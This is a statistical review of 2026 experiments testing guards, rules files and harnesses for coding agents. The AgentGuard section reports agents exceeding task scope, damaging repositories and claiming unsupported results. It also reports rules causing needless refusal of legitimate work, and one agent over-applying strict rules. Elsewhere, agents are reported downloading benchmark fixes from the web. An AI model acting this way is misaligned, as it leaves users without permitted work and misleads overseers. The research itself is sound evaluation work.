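Besides Sharma and colleagues' test of a package-version hook, at least five experiments published in 2026 ran coding agents with and without guards. Two found large gains. The other three found no clear benefit, and in one of them a rules file made one agent much worse. None of the five had enough runs to reliably detect an effect of one or two points.

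### Learned rules on tasks with a trap

*AgentGuard* tests 15 advisory rules using 642 documented failures on 382 tasks from an earlier dataset. The researchers wrote the rules from the failures on 282 of those tasks and kept the other 100 tasks for the test. The agent gets a short instruction to identify the kind of work it is about to do and load only the matching rules.

Each of the 100 tasks involves several steps of work on the code of Click, a Python library for command-line programs, and one step is a trap. It may ask for something unsafe, refer to a file or command that doesn't exist, or be so ambiguous that the agent should ask what it means. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, ran every task three times with the rules and three times without. Three reviewers read all 600 runs and marked a run as abnormal if, for example, the agent went beyond the task's scope, damaged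 the repository or reported a result it had no evidence for.

| | Without rules | With rules | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal runs | 69.0% | 26.7% | −42.3 (−51.7 to −33.0) |
| Trap handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% | +37.7 (+28.3 to +47.0) |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% | −7.0 (−17.0 to +3.0) |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% | +19.3 (+12.7 to +26.7) |
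| Whole task completed successfully | 21.7% | 35.0% | +13.3 (+5.3 to +21.7) |

The intervals are wide because they treat the 100 tasks, not the 300 runs, as the independent observations. A test this noisy can reliably detect a change of about 13 percentage points in the share of abnormal runs. The measured change was three times that, so the rules almost certainly changed how the agent behaved on these tasks.

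The size of the change is less certain. The rules appeared in the record of each guarded run, so the reviewers knew which runs were guarded. The three reviewers agreed closely, but they could all have been biased in the same direction.

Part of the improvement also came from the agent doing less work. The reviewers judged that the rules had made the agent safer in 129 of the 300 guarded runs, but in 29 of those it also left legitimate work undone. In another 25 runs, it left legitimate work undone without becoming any safer. The last row of the table is therefore the most useful, because it counts only runs in which the agent avoided abnormal behaviour, dealt with the trap and finished all the other work it could. The share of such runs rose by 13.3 percentage points, about a third of the fall in the share of abnormal runs.

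### From provoked failures to ordinary work

The shop's team can't use −42.3 points as an estimate of its own hook's aggregate effect, because every task in the test contained a trap and came from a collection in which agents had already gone wrong. In the earlier formula, f × d × p, the test has f = 1 because the rules come into play in every run, and d = 0.69 because 69% of runs would have gone wrong without them. The shop's hook has f = 0.02 and d = 0.5.

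Suppose 1 in 100 of the shop's tasks contains a trap like these, and the rules work just as well there. Out of 1,000 runs, 10 would contain a trap, and the rules would prevent about 4 abnormal runs. Even if all 4 would have delivered a defect, the defect rate would fall by only 0.42 percentage points. Detecting that drop with separate tasks would take about 140,000 runs per arm. Some abnormal runs would not have delivered a defect, because a false claim in the agent's final message counts as abnormal but doesn't affect the code.

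Traps may be more common than that, since people often give ambiguous instructions. But the experiment didn't estimate how common they are, and it included no ordinary tasks to show what the rules do when there is no trap. The agent would read at least the short loading instruction in the other 990 runs too. If it abandoned legitimate work in 5 of them, the shop would lose more finished tasks than it prevented abnormal runs. The closest evidence of such losses is the 7-point fall in completed legitimate work, which could be due to chance. The traps may also have caused many of the refusals, in which case ordinary tasks would suffer less.

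### Two prompts before the first edit

Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, tested two guards on ordinary tasks, using 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of five Python projects. Each agent ran every task five times. One guard was a prompt for the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its plan before editing any code. The other was a prompt to write and run a small failing test first. Both resemble the shop's prompt to list everything that calls a function before changing it. Mehta compared 750 guarded runs, 250 for each combination in the table, with 250 unguarded runs of the same model.

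| | Correct fixes without guard | Correct fixes with guard | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, state the bug first | 44.4% | 46.0% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5, write a test first | 44.4% | 44.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, state the bug first | 65.2% | 64.8% | −0.4 |

Mehta concludes that a whole class of such prompts fails to make the fixes more correct. These numbers are too imprecise for that. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the first difference is

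√(0.444 × 0.556 / 250 + 0.460 × 0.540 / 250) = 4.5 points

so the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +10 points. The prompt could have raised GPT-5's rate of correct fixes by more than a fifth, or lowered it by a sixth. With 250 runs per arm, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 12 points. To detect an effect of 1.6 points, it would have needed about 15,000 runs per arm.

The runs are not fully independent, because each task was run five times in each arm. Both arms used the same 50 tasks, so a paired analysis might narrow the interval for those tasks. The interval for tasks in general would be wider if the prompt's effect varies from task to task. Mehta doesn't give an interval for the difference.

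The results for single projects are even less certain. With the prompt to write a test first, GPT-5 gained 6 points on both Django and matplotlib, a plotting library, and 4 on Astropy, an astronomy library. It lost 10 points on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and 8 on sympy. Mehta's explanation is that the prompt helps with isolated bugs but uses up too much effort on complex projects. However, each change is the difference between two sets of 50 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 10 points, so chance alone would produce five differences of this size.

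There is still good reason to doubt that the prompts help much. On 19 of the 50 tasks, unguarded GPT-5 delivered a wrong patch in all five runs. The five patches for a task tended to resemble each other, which suggests that the model had misread the issue in the same way each time. In one task, Astropy silently converts a certain kind of array to another type when a user adds it to a table. The correct fix removes the conversion. In all five runs, both GPT-5 and Claude instead treated the task as a request to keep the conversion and warn users about it. An agent that misreads an issue this consistently would probably write down the same misreading when a prompt asks for its understanding.

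The rate of correct fixes also differs from the defect rate. Without a guard, GPT-5 delivered a patch in every run, and the patch was wrong in 55.6% of runs. When it was prompted to write a test first, it delivered no patch in six runs, and the share of runs with a wrong patch fell to 53.6%. By the shop's definition, the guard lowered the defect rate by 2 percentage points, although GPT-5 produced one fewer correct fix in 250 runs.

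### Files of instructions for a repository

More than 60,000 public repositories contain a file of instructions for coding agents. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether such files help agents solve tasks. The files reach the agent in the same way as the shop's rules file, but they cover more than guards. Besides giving rules, they often describe the layout of the code and the commands for building and testing it.

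The researchers used two sets of tasks. The first was 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. Its repositories have no such files, so the researchers had the agents generate them. The second was a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written their own files. Four agents ran each task once under each condition, which gives 1,200 runs per condition on the first set and 552 on the second.

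Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set (p = 0.87) and by 2 points on the second (p = 0.37). Files written by developers raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). That result implies a standard error of about 1.9 points and a confidence interval from roughly −1 to +6, so the second set could detect an effect of about 5 points. The developers' files may well help by 2 or 3 points, which would matter a lot to the shop.

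Developers' files also did better than generated ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, so the difference would not remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

The effect on cost was much clearer in the same runs. Generated files raised it by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, with p-values below 0.00001. The agents followed the instructions, running more tests and reading more files. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, often searched for the instruction file and read it again, even though the harness had already loaded it. Agents ignoring the files is therefore an unlikely explanation for why the success rate didn't rise.

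Two features of the new tasks may have hidden a benefit of instruction files. A model rewrote each issue as a detailed specification, which left less for an instruction file to add. Tests alone also determined the score, so a patch that broke a project's coding conventions could still count as a success. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for conventions that an agent couldn't infer from the code.

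A second experiment, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents* (2026), removes the repository's own context file, then either adds the file's full text to the context or gives the agent a hint about where to look things up, and compares the results. Jarmak lists both studies as null or conflicting evidence.

Even if a coding agent clearly did better with a rules file than without one, that would not show that the content of the rules caused the gain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that random rules improved a coding agent's performance as much as rules chosen by experts. To separate the effect of the rules' content from the effect of having any file, an experiment needs a third arm with a file of similar length and no relevant rules. *AgentGuard* had no such arm, so any text that makes the agent more cautious could have produced some of its effect.

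### A test with no defects to prevent

Dhuri included that third arm. Dhuri also fixed the hypotheses, analysis code and criteria for each conclusion before the first run, which prevents a researcher from choosing the most favourable analysis afterwards. Four coding agents built features in up to 20 small web applications for payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control. They worked with no file, the 278-word rules file, or a neutral 280-word file. Each job had three steps, and hidden tests checked the result.

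The main outcome was the number of defects of eight kinds that the rules file was meant to prevent, such as unsafe database queries and inexact arithmetic with money. The automatic checkers raised 11 flags without a file, 6 with the rules file and 14 with the neutral one, but these were the 31 false alarms described earlier. If Dhuri had counted them as real, the rules would have appeared to remove almost half of the defects. Each of the 56 pairs compared one agent's work on one application with and without the rules, and every pair tied at zero real defects.

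This result can't show whether the rules prevent defects. If no unguarded run goes wrong, d is zero in the formula, so the benefit f × d × p is also zero however good the guard is. Such a test can only measure a, the share of runs that the guard makes defective. Dhuri had planned for this. The study could conclude that the file made no difference only if applications made without it averaged at least half a defect each, so the official result was "inconclusive".

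Finding no defects in 57 unguarded jobs doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the jobs are independent, the rate could still be as high as about 5%. A rules file that cut the rate from 5% to zero would be worth having, but this test would not have shown the benefit.

The rules did cause harm on the hidden tests, which were a secondary outcome. The agents passed 98.2% of these tests without a file, 97.0% with the neutral file and 90.9% with the rules. In the paired comparison, the rules lowered the pass rate by 7.7 points, with an interval from −13.4 to −2.6. Almost all of that drop came from Codex CLI, whose pass rate fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Without that agent, the drop was 1.3 points, with an interval from −3.9 to +0.6.

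Codex CLI passed every hidden test with the neutral file, so the length of the rules file was not the problem. One rule required an idempotency key for any operation a caller might retry, and another required the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex CLI applied both, so its code rejected requests without a key, and the hidden tests never send one. The other three agents followed the rule to implement exactly what the task specified.

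Whether this counts as a defect depends on which instruction should have priority, and the tests reflect Dhuri's own reading. But the new code would fail for a team whose existing software sends no keys. The size of Codex CLI's drop is uncertain, with an interval from −53.2 to −11.3 points, because it worked on only 12 applications, once each per arm, and a mistake in the first step usually carried over into the next two.

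### The same checks, enforced and advisory

*EVIACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a guard works better when it can stop the agent, which the experiments above don't show. Its bug-repair system has three enforcing guards. The first uses the output of a failing test to pick three stretches of code that probably contain the bug, and the agent may edit only those. The second rejects patches that don't apply cleanly or don't compile. The third requires the tests that reproduced the bug to pass before the full test suite runs, and if they keep failing, it sends the agent back to look for the bug elsewhere.

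The advisory version runs the same three checks and shows the agent the same results, but the agent may ignore them and continue. Both versions used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the same prompts, time limits and tool-call limits. The researchers also tested the system without guards and with each guard alone. Each version ran three times on each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, for 900 runs per version.

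| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No guards | 68.3% |
| Choice of code to edit only | 70.3% |
| Compile check only | 75.5% |
| Test check only | 75.2% |
| All three, advisory | 72.7% |
| All three, enforced | 81.0% |

The enforced version's solve rate was 8.3 percentage points higher than the advisory version's, with an interval from 5.7 to 11.1. If a task counts as solved when at least two of its three runs succeeded, 42 tasks were solved only with enforcement and 11 only with advice. Making all three checks advisory also did worse than enforcing the compile check alone or the test check alone.

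The difference probably comes from wasted attempts. In one example from another benchmark, a version without guards made 19 failed patches to the wrong file before it reached its limit. An agent that only receives advice can also keep patching the wrong file, while the enforced version eventually has to look elsewhere. The enforced version was also cheaper, at $0.01 per task compared with $0.034.

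Separately, the three guards gained 2.0, 7.2 and 6.8 points, or 16.0 in total. Together they gained only 12.7, so their effects partly overlapped.

This comparison is the strongest evidence that enforcement itself matters. It has more runs per arm than any other comparison between two sets of guards described here, and its arms differ in only one way. The effect is large partly because these guards act in almost every run, while the shop's hook fires in 2% of them, and partly because the system failed on almost a third of the tasks without guards.

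The scoring tests may miss some defects, and a guard that keeps an agent working until tests pass could make such defects more common. The researchers read 25 of the enforced version's successful patches from this benchmark and found that 20 were correct, two passed the tests without properly fixing the bug, and three were unclear. They did not report a similar check of the advisory version, so enforcement may have improved the code by somewhat less than 8.3 points.

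### The results side by side

Meng and colleagues tested a system they had built, and *AgentGuard* also reports researchers' tests of their own system. Two smaller trials were also run by people with a stake in the result. Wynter works for the company that sells the deletion check used in the experiment, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed failures against guards he had written.

The table gives the main comparisons. The last column shows the minimum detectable effect, calculated from the width of each interval. The intervals for Mehta's experiment are calculated as if runs were independent, and those for Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment are estimated from the published p-values. The smallest minimum detectable effect is 4 points, more than six times the effect of the shop's hook.

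| Experiment | Design | Outcome | Effect (points) | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentGuard* | 15 advisory rules, 100 tasks with a trap, 300 runs per arm | Abnormal runs | −42.3 | −51.7 to −33.0 | 13 |
| *AgentGuard* | Same runs | Tasks completed successfully | +13.3 | +5.3 to +21.7 | 12 |
| Mehta | State the bug first, GPT-5, 50 tasks, 250 runs per arm | Correct fixes | +1.6 | −7 to +10 | 12 |
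| Mehta | Write a test first, GPT-5, same tasks | Correct fixes | −0.4 | −9 to +8 | 12 |
| Mehta | State the bug first, Claude, same tasks | Correct fixes | −0.4 | −9 to +8 | 12 |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Generated files, 138 tasks, 552 runs per arm | Tasks solved | −2.0 | −6 to +2 | 6 |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Developers' files, same tasks | Tasks solved | +2.4 | −1 to +6 | 5 |
| Dhuri | Rules file, 56 pairs | Defects of eight kinds | 0 | None, as all pairs tied | Benefit not measurable |
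| Dhuri | Same pairs | Hidden tests passed | −7.7 | −13.4 to −2.6 | 8 |
| Meng and colleagues | Enforced against advisory, 300 tasks, 900 runs per arm | Tasks solved | +8.3 | +5.7 to +11.1 | 4 |

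## Why can a result from another system not be carried over to a new guard set?

The same guards can have a large aggregate effect in one system and almost none in another, because the agents make different mistakes. The shop's team therefore can't rely on a result from someone else's experiment to avoid the expense of a test that can detect a one-point effect.

### The effect as a sum over kinds of defect

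Suppose we sort the defective runs by kind of defect and count a run with several kinds under the most serious one. Then

aggregate effect = a − (q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + q₃s₃ + …)

where

- q₁ is the share of all runs that would deliver a defect of the first kind without the guards (q₂ is the same for the second kind, and so on),
- s₁ is the share of those runs that the guards turn into clean ones,
- a is, as before, the share of all runs that would have been clean and that the guards make defective.

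Suppose another company tests a guard set that stops 60% of outdated package versions, has no effect on other defects and does no harm. Without the guards, 30% of the company's runs deliver a defect, and 40% of those defects are outdated versions. The shop then installs the same guards for its easier tasks, where 10% of runs deliver a defect without them and 5% of those defects are outdated versions.

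| | Other company | The shop |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with any defect, no guards | 30% | 10% |
| Share of defects that are outdated versions | 40% | 5% |
| Runs with an outdated version | 12% | 0.5% |
| Share of these that the guards prevent | 60% | 60% |
| Fall in the defect rate | 7.2 points | 0.3 points |
| Runs per arm to detect it | 580 | 155,000 |

The guards work equally well in both systems, but they lower the shop's defect rate by only a twenty-fourth as many percentage points. Applying the other company's relative reduction to the shop would also overestimate the gain. That company's guards removed 24% of its defects, which would be 2.4 points at the shop's defect rate, eight times the actual reduction of 0.3 points.

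The same guard set can raise the success rate in one system and lower it in another, because it can break runs that would have succeeded. In *TransHarness*, a method for deriving harness improvements from past runs, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate the gain in success rate as the share of failing runs that a change rescues, multiplied by the failure rate, minus the share of successful runs that it breaks, multiplied by the success rate. If a guard set rescues 20% of failing runs and breaks 4% of successful ones, the success rate rises by 3.2 points (6.0 − 2.8) where 30% of runs fail, but falls by 1.6 points (2.0 − 3.6) where 10% fail.

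### A different model

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* shows how much the value of a planning component can depend on the model. The component prompts the model to write a plan before it acts and shows it the plan again at every step. The table gives the results for four models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with one run per task.

| Model | Solved without planning | Solved with planning | Change in points | Ended without an edit, no planning |
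|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | +11.6 | 68.6% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | −2.6 | 15.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | −2.0 | 1.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 69.0% | 68.6% | −0.4 | 2.0% |

Only the first change is significant. Without planning, the smallest model stopped before editing any file in 68.6% of runs, and planning cut that share to 27.8%. The 550B model stopped this early in only 1.4% of runs, so preventing these stops could have added at most 1.4 points. For the 550B and Mistral models, the main benefit of planning was that it cut costs by about 30%.

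The same study replaced a set of tools for reading, searching and editing files with a bare command line. The tools included two guards: a refusal to edit a file that the agent hasn't read, and the error check on Python files described earlier. The tools raised the success rate of the 30B model by 15.0 points and lowered that of the 550B model by 3.6, both significant changes. We can't tell from this experiment how much of either change came from the guards. For Mistral, the tools raised the success rate by 23.2 points on SWE-bench Verified but lowered it by 6.7 on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, a difference of only six tasks.

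Machine-learning engineering shows a similar pattern. Many harnesses in that field run the model's code for it, keep a tree of candidate solutions or coordinate several agents. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared four such harnesses with a single long session that gave the model a few basic tools. On 30 tasks from past data-science competitions, GLM 5.2 earned a medal in 62.5% of competitions with the simple session and 47.1% with the best elaborate harness. An elaborate harness had the higher average only with the smaller model Gemma 4 31B, and the confidence intervals for that model overlapped.

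Brilliantov and colleagues also added components one at a time. Letting the model use files and run commands directly gave by far the largest gain, and no later addition gave a significant one. A model that can run its own code and read the errors no longer needs another program to do this for it. The evidence is weaker for small effects because many of the intervals are wide. For example, the largest gap between two search strategies was 2.7 percentile points, with an interval from −1.4 to +6.6.

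A guard can lose its value when a model stops making the mistake the guard prevents. The harm a guard does also depends on the agent. In Dhuri's test, one agent's score fell by a third under a rules file that barely changed the scores of three others.

### A different harness

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the whole harness but keeping the same model flipped a median of 13% of outcomes between pass and fail. Rerunning the same model in the same harness also flipped a median of 13%, and changing the model flipped 26%.

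No harness was best across all models. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2) when averaged over four models on a larger set of 445 tasks. Small effects could still exist for individual models, because a single run on those 445 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more.

Scores differed widely between harnesses for some combinations of model and task set. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode solved 27 tasks in each of two runs while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a 14-point lead for OpenCode. With the same model on the larger set, these two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

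The deficit with Qwen probably arose because some of the model's responses reached the maximum length and broke off. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 34 of its runs ended this way, 33 of them in failure. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the 73 affected tasks twice, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076). A guard that detects a broken-off response and asks the model to continue might therefore raise OpenCode's score with this model by several points. It would add almost nothing to Claude Code, which already does this, or to mini-SWE-agent, where no run ended this way.

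Two harnesses can also have the same success rate but fail in different ways. Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. OpenCode and OpenHands both solved 50% of the tasks with one model and 46% with the other. In OpenHands, the agent accepted a plausible but wrong solution in 6 of the failures with one model and 8 with the other. OpenCode had no such failures with either model, but more of its runs hit the time limit. A guard that makes the agent recheck its work before finishing could prevent failures on up to 12% or 16% of tasks in OpenHands, depending on the model, and none in OpenCode.

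The labels may make the contrast look larger than it is. Vats and Golev assigned them with a fixed rule after the runs, and the harnesses had different limits. For example, OpenCode had no cap on the number of steps, so a run that would have reached the cap in another harness counted as a timeout. Still, a team can't learn from a published success rate alone which mistakes its own guards could prevent.

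### Different tasks, guards and scoring

The mix of tasks changes how often each kind of defect occurs, as Sharma and colleagues' test of a package-version hook showed. Agents with web access can also look up published fixes for public tasks, which they can't do for private ones. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and they downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network. A guard tested with web access on would have had few mistakes to prevent.

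Existing guards reduce the number of defects a new one can prevent. In the earlier example, the shop's hook prevents 6 defects on its own but only 3 more when the test is already in place.

The wording and enforcement of a guard affect the share of defects it prevents. Meng and colleagues' three checks helped far more when the harness enforced them than when the agent could ignore them. Xia and colleagues varied the wording of advisory guidance on a benchmark of 113 tasks. The agent solved 73.2% of the tasks without guidance and 76.4% with guidance to reassess the problem using the current task's requirements and evidence. It solved only 65.5% when the guidance appeared at the same moments but prescribed a particular correction. In another of their examples, a draft rule told the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures, which would also have made it change code unrelated to its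 task. The revised rule asked it to fix only the failures caused by its own change and report the others.

Finally, two teams can score the same patches differently. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness on 183 tasks from FeatureBench, a coding benchmark. On average, the share of target tests that a patch made pass rose from 23.9% to 30.7%, but each configuration fully solved 5 tasks, so a team that counted only solved tasks would see no gain. Scoring errors can also change the result. With the shop's scorer, the other company's 7.2 points would appear as 4.7.

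### What would license a transfer

Researchers in other sciences face the same question when they want to apply a trial's result to a different population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, define *transportability* as "a license to transfer causal effects" from experiments to a population where researchers can only observe. Their method starts with a diagram of cause and effect that marks where the two populations may differ. Before collecting any data, researchers can use the diagram to work out whether a transfer is possible and what they would need to measure in each population.

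A team can carry over a result from another system only if the guards prevent the same share of each kind of defect in both systems, and the team knows how often each kind occurs in its own system without the guards. It can then multiply each borrowed share by its own frequency for that kind and add the results. It also needs an estimate of the harm, a, for its own agent.

The first condition is most plausible for an enforcing guard that tests something mechanical. For example, the check in Sharma and colleagues' hook works the same way whichever model wrote the version number. The model still has to act on the hook's message, but that takes little skill. A rule such as "choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous" depends much more on how the model interprets it, so the share of defects it prevents is less likely to carry over. The kinds of defect also have to be narrow. "Logic error"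 covers so many different mistakes that two systems could have the same number of them and still differ in how many a guard can stop.

The frequencies need to be measured even for a mechanical guard, because Sharma and colleagues found that one model declared outdated versions about three times as often as another on the same tasks.

The shop can make this measurement without an experiment, by having someone sort the defects from unguarded runs. In 1,000 such runs on its easier tasks, it would expect about 5 with an outdated version. If it found 5, the true frequency could plausibly be between 0.16% and 1.2%. Multiplying that range by the borrowed 60% predicts that the guards would lower the defect rate by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. This estimate is useful because it needs only 1,000 runs, while a direct test needs 155,000 per arm, but it depends entirely on the 60% holding in the shop's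 system. If the guards prevented only 30% of outdated versions there, the true effect would be half the prediction, and the shop could not tell this from the 1,000 unguarded runs.

The team can also check a hook's harm with little effort by looking at the runs where it fires, but the harm from a rules file is as hard to measure as its benefit.

### Improvements that did carry over

Some harness changes have helped outside the setting where they were developed. Lewis tested a package that shortens old tool results as the model's context window fills up, warns the model when it keeps repeating a failed command, and blocks or corrects a few predictable command mistakes. After finalizing its configuration on Qwen3.6, Lewis applied the package unchanged to three more models. All four models attempted the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, once per arm, with a small context window of 20,480 tokens.

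| Model | Solved without the package | Solved with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 43 | 72 | 17 |
| Devstral | 22 | 53 | 18 |
| Nemotron | 16 | 25 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 | 32 | 54 | 13 |

Every model improved, although Nemotron's gain in solved tasks is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). The size of the improvement varied between models, with the largest gain more than three times the smallest.

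The gain also depended on the size of the context window. Without the package, a run ended when its window was full, even if the patch was unfinished. With a window of 262,144 tokens, fewer than 1% of runs reached the limit, and Qwen3.6 solved 102 tasks without the package and 101 with it. The 95% interval for that difference was −5.9 to +4.7 points.

The harness study with four models found the same dependence. With a 32,000-token window, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed without context management, and adding it raised the success rate by an average of 35.7 points. With a 128,000-token window, 8.7% overflowed and the gain was 2.7 points. If the whole gain came from runs that would have overflowed, context management made 45% of those runs succeed with the small window and 31% with the large one. That share fell moderately, while overflow became nine times rarer.

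Xia and colleagues looked for improvements that would work on unfamiliar tasks. Their method compares successful and failed runs of the same task and writes a policy, a piece of guidance with a condition for when to show it. For example, one policy appears after a check written by the agent passes and prompts the agent to consider whether it has tested every requirement. A separate review rejects policies that depend on the solution to the original task. The researchers built the policies from runs of 100 tasks and tested them, unchanged, on two other benchmarks.

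The average score rose by 1.1 to 7.9 points in all twelve combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Xia and colleagues give intervals for four of these gains, and all four include zero. Twelve gains out of twelve would rarely happen by chance, so the policies probably help somewhat, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers built a new set of policies for each combination of model and harness, so the experiment shows transfer only between tasks.

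Changes from another method, Meta-Harness, raised the score by 2.0 points on the tasks used to develop them but lowered it by 4.1 points on one of the new benchmarks. If that loss is as uncertain as the policies' gain on the same benchmark, its interval also includes zero.

The package and the policies both respond to events the harness can observe during a run, such as a full window, a repeated failure or a passing check. These events can occur with any model or task. The agents also had many failures left to fix. Without the package, Qwen3.6 failed 126 of the 169 tasks in the small window, and the agents without policies failed between 27% and 44% of the tasks on one of the two benchmarks. Both groups of researchers measured the effect again in the new setting. Their results give the shop a reason to try such guards, but it can't use their numbers for its own system.

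### Borrowed estimates of noise

The amount of noise also differs between systems. To detect a 1-point effect, a test needs 8 passes per arm if the standard deviation is 0.7 points, the smallest that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, and 51 if it is 1.8 points, the largest they measured.

Suppose a team borrows a standard deviation of 0.7 and makes 8 passes per arm, but its own agent's standard deviation is 1.8. Its test has a power of about 20% instead of 80%, and an estimate has to reach about 1.8 points to be significant. A team that borrows 1.8 when its own value is 0.7 runs 43 unnecessary passes per arm. With 500 tasks per pass, that is 43,000 extra runs across both arms, or about $43,000 at $1 each.

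The share of tasks that flip varies just as much. In Liu and Han's experiment, reruns flipped a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, but only 6 to 8% of the larger set with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. To detect a 1-point effect, a paired test needs about 10,200 tasks if 13% flip and about 5,500 if 7% do. The shop can estimate its own flip share by running the same tasks twice without changing the setup. With 500 tasks and a true share of 7%, the estimate will usually be within about 2 points.

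## Which designs could detect a small effect with fewer runs?

The shop's hook fires in 2% of runs. The other 98% add noise to a comparison of all runs but no information about the hook, so leaving them out reduces the number of runs needed more than any other design change.

### Comparing only the runs in which a guard would fire

In the control arm, the team installs a silent version of the hook, which inspects every command but logs the ones it would have refused and lets them through. The team then compares only the runs in which the hook fired at least once, either by refusing a command in the guarded arm or by logging one in the control arm.

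In the running example, 10 of 20 runs where the hook would fire end in a defect without the hook, and 4 of 20 do with it. Detecting a fall from 50% to 20% takes about 36 of these runs per arm. At a 2% firing rate, that means about 1,800 runs per arm instead of 69,000, and the team has to judge only 72 patches instead of 138,000. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, needs about 45 runs per arm where the hook would fire, or 2,250 runs per arm overall.

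Leaving out the other runs makes the effect 50 times larger, which alone would cut the number of runs required by a factor of 2,500. But only one run in 50 counts, so the reduction would be 50-fold. It is actually 38-fold because outcomes vary more when the defect rate is near 50%. *Zero to Hero*, written at Airbnb, gives the same rule of thumb for websites: if 5% of users reach a feature, the variance falls about twentyfold.

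The shop then has to convert the result back into an effect over all runs. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) works out this step for web experiments. If the shop measured a 30-point fall with 36 firings per arm, the interval would run from about 9 to 51 points. Multiplying by 2% gives 0.2 to 1.0 points over all runs.

The method is common in online experiments. Wayfair, a furniture retailer, describes a test in which an improvement showed up in the smaller group of affected users. Jarmak applied the same idea to coding agents and dropped a task from a test of a search tool because the agent worked on it for 41 turns without calling the tool. Such a rule has to depend only on whether the agent used the tool, and the team has to set it before seeing any outcomes.

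*Network experimentation at scale* (2020) states two assumptions behind the method. The arm must not affect whether a guard fires, and runs without a firing must turn out the same in both arms. A hook that does nothing until it fires meets both, because the two arms are identical up to the first firing. Faulty logging can still invalidate the comparison. According to Microsoft, about 10% of LinkedIn's tests of this kind used to have unbalanced groups. The shop should therefore check that the two arms have similar numbers of firings. With 72 firings in total, a split of 45 to 27 would be a warning sign.

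A rules file meets neither assumption, since the model reads it in every run. If the file explains the hook, the agent may avoid the forbidden command, so the hook fires less often and in a different set of runs. The comparison would also leave out the 3 defects per 1,000 runs that the text causes elsewhere. The estimated gain would be 0.6 percentage points, when the true gain is 0.3.

This design also works for advisory guards that have a specific trigger. If the harness shows a reminder only after a certain event, such as an edit to a test file, it can record that event in the control arm without showing the reminder, just as it can run a hook silently. Moving a rule from the rules file into such a reminder therefore makes its effect much easier to measure.

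Without a silent arm, the log records only attempts. Dhuri placed a gate between the agents and a simulated web service to block requests to forbidden addresses. Dhuri planned to run two of the arms both with and without the gate, but ran them only with it. The study could therefore count the blocked attempts but not tell how many would have succeeded without the gate.

Some guards, such as a second model that reviews each patch, are too expensive to use on every control run. *Zero to Hero* derives an unbiased estimate for experiments that record firings only in the treated arm. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) instead checks a random sample of the observations, which introduces a bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

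### Continuing one run with and without the guard

The team can also copy a run, including its files and conversation, at the moment the hook would first fire. One copy continues with the command blocked and the other with it allowed. Both copies share the same task and earlier actions, so differences in these don't add noise to the comparison.

Each firing now supplies data for both arms, so the shop needs 36 firings in total rather than 36 per arm. This halves the number of full runs to about 1,800. The shop can also continue each copy several times, and a continuation costs less than a full run.

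In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) used this design to measure how much a saved copy of the agent's work shortens recovery after a crash. They ran 53 pairs of continuations on 12 SWE-bench Verified tasks and randomized the order within each pair. They could not hold the model's randomness constant, so they repeated each comparison two or three times and calculated the intervals over tasks rather than pairs. One saved copy cut recovery time by 100 seconds compared with none, with an interval from 72 to 131 seconds. Making a copy took 4.4 seconds.

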